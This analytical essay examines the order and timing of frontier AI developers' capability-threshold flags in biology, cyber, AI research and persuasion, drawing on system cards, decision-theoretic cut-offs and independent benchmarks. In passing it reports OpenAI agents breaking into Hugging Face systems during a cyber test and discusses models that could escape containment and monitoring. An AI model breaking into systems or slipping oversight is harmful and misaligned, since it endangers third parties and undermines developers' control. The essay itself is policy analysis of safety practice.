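As a precaution, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". Publishing such a report is one consequence of raising a flag, but Anthropic did not raise one.

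OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 five days later. Anthropic's benchmarks could not rule out that the model had reached the AI research threshold. If Anthropic had treated that result as it had treated a similar one in biology, the first AI research flag would have appeared within days of OpenAI's first High flag for cyber. The nine-month gap between those domains in the record is due in large part to how the two companies handled uncertain results that week.

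Anthropic's AI research flag of 10 November 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, not just that it couldn't rule this out, but it based the statement on expected progress rather than existing models.

The flag is therefore confirmed in the sense that Anthropic declared its condition met, although the evidence was partly a forecast. METR's view that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold gives some support to the forecast, but less than a finding that they had crossed it would. A week later, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that already existed, met the company's High level.

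### The order counted three ways

The table leaves out the medium ratings on OpenAI's old scale and combines the flags of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Domain | First precautionary flag | First confirmed flag | First flag of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | None from OpenAI; Anthropic probably in 2026 | May 2025 |
| Cyber | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | September 2026, Astra | February 2026 |
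| AI research | None | November 2026, Anthropic, then GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |
| Persuasion | None | None | None |

The familiar order of biology, cyber and AI research appears only in the last column, which combines precautionary and confirmed flags. If only precautionary flags count, biology still comes before cyber, but AI research has no flag. OpenAI's confirmed flags alone put cyber first and AI research second, with none for biology.

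Anthropic eventually judged that a Claude model had met its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, which complicates the order of confirmed flags. This judgment probably came at least nine months after the flag for Opus 4, because the distinction between known and novel weapons matches the thresholds Anthropic adopted in February 2026. It could have come before or after OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber flag. Because it concerned a later model, it doesn't show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold in May 2025.

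The same difficulty arose in a prediction market that asked whether Anthropic's models would reach the ASL-3 threshold for biology before those for AI research and long software tasks. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Opus 4, a participant asked whether that settled the question. The reply was that it probably didn't yet, because the rules required Anthropic to find that a model qualified, and Anthropic had explicitly not done so. By that standard, the Opus 4 flag, which is usually listed first in the chronology, didn't count.

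### What each kind of flag can date

The case for counting precautionary flags is that developers act on them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, failing to rule out a threshold had the same practical effect as reaching it. With Opus 4, the company introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. OpenAI paused work on Astra while its Critical flag was still precautionary. A chronology of only confirmed flags would omit Anthropic's response and date OpenAI's more than three weeks late.

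Waiting for confirmation is also risky if the model is dangerous, because confirmation takes time. Anthropic observed that it takes longer as models approach a threshold. In Astra's case, OpenAI later judged that the precaution had been right.

But the timing of precautionary flags depends partly on how good the tests are. A developer with weak tests flags its models earlier because it can't clear models that better tests could. The Opus 4 flag also depended on a plan Anthropic made before it knew the results, so its date partly reflects when the company was ready to launch a model with new safeguards. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported the chief scientist's view that such models "might" help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. That is a reason for safeguards, but it doesn't show when models gained the capability.

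The case of Opus 4.6 also weakens the argument from action. Anthropic acted on its uncertainty about AI research by writing the sabotage report, but it did not raise a flag. If precautionary flags are supposed to mark when a developer had to respond, they must appear whenever the developer is equally unsure, and they haven't. Why a developer might want more caution in one domain than in another is a separate question.

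To estimate when models reached each threshold, it is better to use the interval between the last model the developer placed below it and the first it confirmed above it. The precautionary flag falls inside that interval. The table does this for OpenAI's High level, assuming that a model at Critical has also reached High.

| Domain | Last model placed below High | First model confirmed at High or above |
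|---|---|---|
| Biology | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | None |
| Cyber | GPT-5.2-Codex, before February 2026 | Astra, September 2026 |
| AI research | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

If OpenAI's determinations are correct, its models reached High in cyber before they reached it in AI research. The system card that confirmed Astra as Critical in cyber also placed it below High in AI research. Astra had solved 32 of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's own experiments, which was short of the warning score. This comparison doesn't depend on any precautionary flag.

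The evidence doesn't limit the date for biology in the same way. OpenAI's models may have crossed the High threshold in the summer of 2025, when the company first flagged the risk, or at any time since, or they may not have crossed it yet. Biology could therefore come before cyber, between cyber and AI research, or after both.

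## How do the costs of missed dangers and false alarms affect when a flag is raised?

Developers have flagged biology on less complete evidence than cyber or AI research. This could be reasonable if mistakes do more harm in some domains than in others.

### A rule for cautious flagging

Let p be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let F be the cost of a false positive, such as unnecessary safeguards and frustrated customers. Let M be the cost of a false negative, which is the extra harm that follows when a dangerous model goes without safeguards. Flagging is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Not flagging has an expected cost of p × M. The developer should flag when

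p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 99F), the developer should flag once p exceeds 1 percent. If it is only three times as bad (M = 3F), the cut-off is 25 percent.

To turn these cut-offs into dates, suppose the developer always has identical evidence about two domains, and in each the log-odds that the model has crossed the threshold, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by 1 each quarter. The odds are 1 to 99 at the 1 percent cut-off and 33 times higher, 1 to 3, at the 25 percent cut-off. Since ln 33 ≈ 3.5, the developer flags one domain about three and a half quarters, or ten and a half months, before the other. Starting from 1 percent, p reaches 2.7, 6.9 and 16.9 percent in successive quarters and passes 25 percent halfway through the fourth.

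In practice, developers add safety buffers, such as Anthropic's former sixfold margin in effective compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a buffer can also be measured in months. Under the rule, the buffer should be wider where the harm from a missed danger (M) is larger relative to the harm from a false alarm (F).

A low cut-off also makes it harder to clear a model. If p starts at 20 percent, a developer with a cut-off of 25 percent doesn't need to flag, but one with a cut-off of 1 percent must flag unless new evidence cuts the odds about 25-fold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean safety test provides. In one example, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that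 it is unsafe fall by only 23 percent, which would take p from 20 to about 16 percent. By Kaur's formula, a 25-fold cut would take roughly 6,400 prompts with no harmful answers. Kaur studies how often models misbehave, not capability thresholds, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a test separates safe from dangerous models poorly.

The rule leaves out the option of collecting more evidence before deciding. It also treats F as fixed, although a developer can limit F by withdrawing a flag that turns out to be wrong. Some missed dangers can't be reversed this way, such as a pathogen that has started to spread.

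### What mistakes cost in each domain

Developers don't publish F or M, but the safeguards they attach to each threshold give some idea of F, and their descriptions of the harm give some idea of M. The table draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Safeguards | Harm the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Stronger security; protection against misuse before release | More frequent terrorist attacks with known agents |
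| OpenAI High, cyber | As for biology, plus protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use | Existing kinds of cyberattack at greater scale |
| OpenAI High, AI research | Stronger security | None directly; AI progress may be starting to accelerate |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Millions of deaths |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Same halt | Catastrophe through attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI systems |
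| OpenAI Critical, AI research | Same halt | New risks that outpace human oversight |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Maintain ASL-3 protections | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports | Several threats to international security developing very quickly |

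The case for a low cut-off is clearest in biology. At its Critical level, OpenAI warns that society has few safeguards against a new agent that kills many people and spreads easily. The harm it describes at High is less extreme. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, gives his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He doesn't put help for novices with biological and chemical weapons among the very highest stakes, which shows that even people who work on these safeguards disagree about M.

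False alarms in biology do fairly little harm because few customers need the information that the safeguards block. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at long, detailed help with weapons and did not try to block single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It expected the filters to catch some legitimate questions and to need moderately more computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

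Anthropic's filters took a lot of staff time. According to Karnofsky, employees had to build them into the company's products, keep their running costs low, answer complaints about blocked questions, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies used the same filters. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Many cyber harms are recoverable. A company can restore files from backups and repair the flaw that let the attacker in. But OpenAI also points to a less recoverable harm at the High level. A model that can work for long periods without direction and break out of the systems that contain and monitor it could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. M in cyber may therefore be much larger than the damage from ordinary cyberattacks suggests.

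False alarms also do more harm in cyber because filters hinder defenders too, and companies have to weigh that harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

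AI research is harder to classify because the cost of raising a flag varies so much between thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold requires only security controls that the company already needs for biology and cybersecurity, so a flag adds little cost. A flag at the Critical threshold calls for a halt in development, which would be very expensive for a company competing to build better models.

Anthropic's earlier policy also attached severe consequences to its upper thresholds. Reaching the threshold for either new biological weapons or dramatically faster AI research would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this quickly enough without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends that level of security to the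 whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. Many of the measures it does promise for AI research were already among its safety goals, so F is now far lower than in 2025.

### Flags become cheaper once safeguards exist

Much of F is the cost of building safeguards for the first time. A developer that has already built them pays only to run them on the next model. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and starts work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

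Suppose M is 99 units and F, the cost of a false alarm, is 33 units while the developer has no safeguards. The cut-off is then 25 percent. If building the safeguards lowers F to 1 unit, the cut-off drops to 1 percent. A model with a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold would go from unflagged to flagged without having changed.

Anthropic's early decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 partly fits this pattern. Readiness may also explain why that biology flag has lasted, since uncertainty is enough to justify keeping protections that are already running. More than nine months after the decision, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

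OpenAI also prepared before its first High flags. It described its preparations for biology in June 2025, a month before it flagged ChatGPT agent. In December 2025, two months before the first High flag for cyber, it was planning as though every new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But it had good reason to expect a model to reach that level, because its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. The flags could have followed the preparations because OpenAI was ready, or because its forecast was right.

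The filters have since become cheaper to run and refuse fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, which made it less practical to use. It reports that the new system refuses 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds only about 1 percent to computing costs. If the total cost of a false alarm fell tenfold, the cut-off in log-odds would fall by ln 10, or about 2.3. At the rate assumed earlier, the flag would come seven months sooner.

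### Do developers follow the rule?

No developer states a rule of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covered twelve companies in December 2025, found that none expressed acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability or documented how it decided what risk to accept. NVIDIA came closest, with a score that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but it didn't appear to connect the score to specific risk scenarios.

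OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It wants tests with high precision, so that few of the models flagged are safe, and high recall, so that few dangerous models are missed. It doesn't say how much of one it would give up for the other, which F and M are supposed to determine. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it also didn't give a number for how far.

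The rule is therefore an interpretation of what developers do, and someone could make almost any flag date look rational by choosing suitable values of F and M. A more informative test is whether the same rough values explain several decisions.

The consequences of missed dangers and false alarms explain fairly well why OpenAI's first High flag needed less evidence in biology than in cyber. They explain less well why Anthropic did not flag Claude Opus 4.6 for AI research, because the required security was already in place and a false alarm would have had fairly minor consequences. They can account for that decision only if Anthropic also thought that failing to notice a crossed threshold would do little harm.

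The August 2026 flag for Astra is the hardest case to explain. If cyber harms are recoverable and false alarms are burdensome, OpenAI should have waited for strong evidence. Instead, it raised a precautionary flag within days, even though its framework attached the most burdensome response to the Critical level.

There are several ways to reconcile this with the rule. M is much higher at Critical than at High because the harms include attacks on military and industrial systems. The probability may also have been well above any reasonable cut-off by 7 August, since OpenAI later confirmed the finding. F was also lower than the framework implies, because OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra.

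A recent accident had also changed the costs. In July, while taking a cyber test, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening security at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The accident would have caused some of these costs even without the flag. Because OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its controls, it had less to lose by flagging Astra. The accident had also made it harder to dismiss the harm a capable model could do during testing.

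Two weeks before the flag, several AI safety experts argued that the break-in showed OpenAI's existing models were already at Critical, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and Astra was not involved in the break-in. The August flag was quick relative to OpenAI's tests of Astra, but late if those experts were right about the earlier models.

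### Could commercial interest explain the same pattern?

So far, F and M have counted costs to everyone. A company might count mainly its own. It pays for most of a false alarm through lost sales and delayed research, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If the company counts only a share s of that harm, its cut-off becomes

F / (F + s × M)

With M = 99F and s = 3 percent, the cut-off is about 25 percent. A company that ignores most of the harm to others would therefore flag a catastrophic risk as late as a public-spirited company would flag a risk with M = 3F.

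Commercial interest and public-spirited caution would both lead to early flags in biology, where filters affect few customers, and later flags where safeguards restrict popular products or slow research, so the order of flags isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy. The new policy still leaves the company to judge its own arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if it cares enough about the outcome.

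Astra's flag counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, since OpenAI raised it before release and accepted further restrictions on its own research. But after a public accident, missing a second danger would have hurt OpenAI too. A flag may also advertise a model, because customers who want a strong one for cyber defence could take "Critical" as a recommendation.

Some reluctance to raise false alarms can also be in the public interest. Karnofsky worries that a company that paused alone, and could not show others that the risk was high, would seem to be crying wolf. If governments then took later warnings less seriously, the false alarm would harm the public as well as the company.

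### Reasonable caution, misleading dates

There is a strong case for using different cut-offs in different domains. Suppose a developer applied the 25 percent cut-off in a domain where a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 99F). Just before flagging, it would be accepting an expected loss of 24.75F to avoid one of 0.75F, 33 times smaller. Applying the 1 percent cut-off everywhere would restrict useful cyber work on very weak evidence. People will still disagree about the right cut-offs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about audit thresholds, noting that some people would rather accept unnecessary audits while others would rather accept a few missed dangers.

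However, a policy that is right for the developer can still mislead people who read its flags as a timeline of capability. OpenAI's first High flags for biology and cyber were about seven months apart, or 2.3 quarters. If log-odds rose by 1 a quarter in both domains, a difference in caution alone would produce that gap if the ratio of M to F were about ten times as high in biology (e^2.3 ≈ 10). If log-odds rose by 2 a quarter, the ratio would have to be about 100 times as high. Neither figure is absurd, because biological misuse could cause a pandemic, while people can repair most of the damage from cyberattacks.

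Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing their estimate of p with each determination, including for models they don't flag. Readers could then compare when each domain reached the same probability, whatever cut-off the developer used.

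## Do different developers' flags come in the same order?

One developer's flag dates can't show whether their order comes from capability or from where the developer set its thresholds, but comparing several developers' dates might. Suppose three companies set their thresholds separately. One might set a low bar for biology and a high one for cyber, while another does the reverse. If all three still flag biology first, the cause is probably something they have in common rather than their individual choices. According to the agreement argument, that common cause is capability.

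For the argument to work, the companies' flags must come in the same order, and the companies must not share anything else that could have produced the agreement, such as similar thresholds. The second condition matters for the same reason that agreement between witnesses counts for more if they haven't talked to each other.

Google DeepMind offers the best test because its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* already had thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research in May 2024, and because the company reports alerts separately from Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

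### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's first alert was for cyber. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, last updated on 9 May 2025, reports that a March version of the model reached the alert threshold but remained below the cyber critical capability level (CCL). The model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges in a set of hacking tests, but only 1 of 13 hard ones. Biology triggered no alert. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 for biology later in May.

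A biology alert followed on 1 August for a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model's knowledge of some CBRN scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, and the company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution.

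The company had also improved its tests. Specialists probed Deep Think in depth for dangerous help, and the company said its evolving evaluations had made it better at identifying uplift. Some of the delay between the cyber and biology alerts may therefore come from better testing.

The biology alert then disappeared. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its CCL definitions to single out the most critical threats and began to assess a model's expected harm more directly, instead of focusing mainly on capability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, concluded that Deep Think had been below the CBRN CCL after all and placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold.

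A drop in capability doesn't explain the lack of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro well. The model did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about as well as they did on a virology test. Google DeepMind's experts found that it mostly saved people time and gave them little they couldn't find on the web, which wasn't enough for an alert under the new method.

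The cyber alert remained for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the same result for every domain in February 2026.

| Published | Model | CBRN | Cyber | Manipulation | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No alert | Alert, below CCL | No threshold yet | No alert |
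| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert, CCL undecided | Alert, below CCL | No threshold yet | Below CCL |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No alert | Alert, below CCL | No alert | No alert |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No alert | Alert, below CCL | No alert | No alert |

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) again placed a model below the cyber CCL after extra tests. For the other domains, the company relied on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged the new model unlikely to reach any CCL.

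Google strengthened its protections against CBRN and cyber misuse together when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, as Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covered tests of safeguards in both domains. A model with such safeguards has not necessarily reached a CCL. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro, which was below the alert threshold.

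For AI research, the Argon report found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some components of the work. This is evidence that Google's acceleration CCL had not been crossed. Later that month, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity", but that compares it with other models and doesn't place it above or below a CCL.

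### Two readings of Google's order

If alerts count as flags, cyber came first at Google DeepMind, by about three months. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised their first biology flags because they could not rule out that their models had reached the thresholds themselves. The closest equivalent at Google DeepMind is the biology result for Deep Think, because the company later wrote that it initially "could not rule out" the CCL. It ruled out the cyber CCL in every report up to May 2026. If flags are limited to thresholds that a company could not rule out, biology came first at Google DeepMind too, although the company later cleared the model.

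Which reading is right depends on how far each alert threshold is below its CCL. Google DeepMind sets each threshold low enough that, if a model is below it, no model developed before the next regular round of tests should reach the CCL. If capability grows by g points a month and tests are τ months apart, the threshold must be at least g × τ points below the CCL. If every threshold were exactly that far below, each alert would come one testing interval before its CCL was reached, and the alerts would appear in the same order as the CCL crossings.

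The reports don't fit such even spacing. In cyber, about 14 months passed between the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which still had not reached the CCL. In biology, it was already uncertain at the first alert whether the model had reached the CCL. One explanation is that the cyber alert was set much further below its CCL, so it could have come first even if Gemini was closer to the biology CCL. Another is that the cyber tests were better at showing that a model had not reached the CCL. Google DeepMind says only that the alerts are "significantly below" the CCLs, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

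By November 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had opposite results. OpenAI had flagged biology but placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber, while Google DeepMind had an alert for cyber and none for biology. Google DeepMind's alerts are meant to come early, which explains the cyber difference but not the biology one, since Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold in biology. Gemini may have been weaker in biology, but the companies also handled uncertainty differently. Google DeepMind judged that the model's answers lacked the detail and novelty to cause additional severe harm, while OpenAI kept its precautionary flag.

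### How many comparisons are left?

The table below compares the three developers. Google DeepMind has two rows because its record supports two readings.

| Developer and event | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | July 2025 | Feb 2026 | Nov 2026 | No threshold since April 2025 |
| Anthropic, threshold met or not ruled out | May 2025 | No threshold | Nov 2026 | No threshold |
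| Google DeepMind, alert | Aug 2025 | By 9 May 2025 | None by Feb 2026 | None by Feb 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, CCL not ruled out | Aug 2025 | None by May 2026 | None by May 2026 | None by May 2026 |

Four domains make six pairs, so three developers could provide up to 18 orderings. Anthropic has thresholds in only two of the four domains and provides one ordering. OpenAI provides three. Google DeepMind has thresholds in all four domains, but only three of its six pairs can be compared with another developer's, because no other developer's current framework has a persuasion threshold.

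That makes seven orderings across three pairs of domains. One ordering in each pair is the reference for the others, which leaves four comparisons between developers. If Google DeepMind's alerts count, three of the four agree. Biology comes before AI research at all three companies, and cyber comes before AI research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those two companies differ on whether biology or cyber came first. If only failures to rule out a CCL count, Google DeepMind has no order for cyber and AI research, and the other three comparisons all agree, including the one for biology and cyber.

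This isn't much evidence. If each company's order were random, two companies would agree on a given pair half the time, and three would agree a quarter of the time. The comparisons also overlap, because a company that flags biology before cyber and cyber before AI research must also flag biology before AI research. Only one comparison covers biology and cyber, the pair that most needs explaining, and its result depends on how one reads Google DeepMind's record.

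The agreement about AI research may come from demanding thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a human-written solution scores 1, but it was still below Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The company has reason to set the threshold this high, because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do. But if Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set their thresholds close to full automation of research, their AI research flags will come late whether or not models are weak in that domain.

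Google DeepMind's lack of a persuasion flag is more informative than the other companies', because Google DeepMind had a persuasion threshold and tested for it. In the study for Gemini 3 Pro, 610 people either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The chatbot worked better than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold. The other two companies had no comparable test, so this result can't show whether developers agree.

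### Borrowed thresholds

The main objection to the agreement argument is that the developers didn't write their frameworks independently. OpenAI's framework credits Meta's and Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its framework after OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs, so it could have learned from them.

Companies also discuss thresholds through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found "slight variations on the same core" threshold, which is met if a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. In February 2026, the Forum also described an emerging consensus on cyber thresholds.

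Developers' flags can come in the same order because their thresholds are similar, even if their models are equally capable in each domain. Suppose every company sets its thresholds within 5 points of a common value, which is 60 for biology and 80 for cyber. Every company's models start at 50 in both domains and gain 2 points a month. All the biology flags then fall between month 2.5 and month 7.5, and all the cyber flags between month 12.5 and month 17.5. Even a hundred companies would all flag biology first, because adding companies averages out their individual differences but doesn't remove the 20-point gap between the common values.

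The developers' evidence also overlaps. Google DeepMind tests its models on virology troubleshooting questions like those Anthropic and OpenAI use. For Gemini 3 Pro, it also considered early results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial that the Forum coordinated and helped fund. The trial measured how much several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work. If companies rely on the same trial, a flaw in it could push all their determinations in the same direction.

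### Separate models, tests and decisions

A defender of the agreement argument can reply that each company still has to make most of the judgments itself, even with shared wording. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must decide for themselves what counts as "significant" uplift, and that this makes results harder to compare. The companies also use different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI compared their models with the tools of a fixed year, while Amazon and Meta used the tools currently available. Microsoft had a separate, higher level for models that help low-skilled people make known weapons, while OpenAI had one level for all novices.

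Testing differs even more in cyber. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists to estimate what each stage had cost the attackers. It then used its hacking challenges to judge how far a model could reduce those costs. OpenAI also started from real attacks but tested for three skills. The two companies could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

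The reply is right that shared wording doesn't dictate the result, since Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro in biology while OpenAI's flag stayed in place. But this is evidence of independence only because the companies disagreed, and the argument from agreement works only if they decide independently and still agree. They agree on AI research, but demanding thresholds could explain that. Their decisions look most independent on biology and cyber, where it isn't clear that they agree.

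The developers' separate decisions are better evidence about timing within biology than about the order of flags across domains. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using similar definitions, each found that they could not rule out that one of their own models had reached a biology threshold. The models had probably reached roughly similar levels of biological knowledge by then, although similar tests may also have become saturated at about the same time. Neither explanation implies that the models were less capable in cyber than in biology.

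## What order do measurements independent of the developers' thresholds show?

Researchers have measured AI models in all four domains without relying on any developer's threshold. The order of the domains depends on whether they are ranked by how many experts a model surpasses, how long a task it can complete, how much it improves results, or how much harm people have already done with it.

### Experts surpassed

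Anthropic and OpenAI took their virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model did better on that test than 94 percent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and several groups of people persuaded others in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically talked for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

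The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

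The debaters' coaching included practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 online workers and debaters, and none exceeded AI's average.

AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

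The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI was therefore competing with people in these experiments by around November 2025, about three months before OpenAI's first High flag for cyber.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time a year later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports later AISI results in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

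These scores don't measure what share of experts the models surpass. The closest evidence is the opinion of people who have used the models. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But the lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. It found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

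AI research is the field in which models fall furthest short of experts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design tests for its own work and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had rated High for AI self-improvement.

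By this measure, persuasion and biology are ahead, cyber is probably third and AI research is last.

### Length of tasks

METR published the latest figures for its time horizon, the best-known measure of autonomy, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks.

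AISI defines a model's cyber time horizon as the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, a stricter threshold than METR's 50 percent. AISI reported a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure its horizon accurately.

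One of AISI's simulated network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access.

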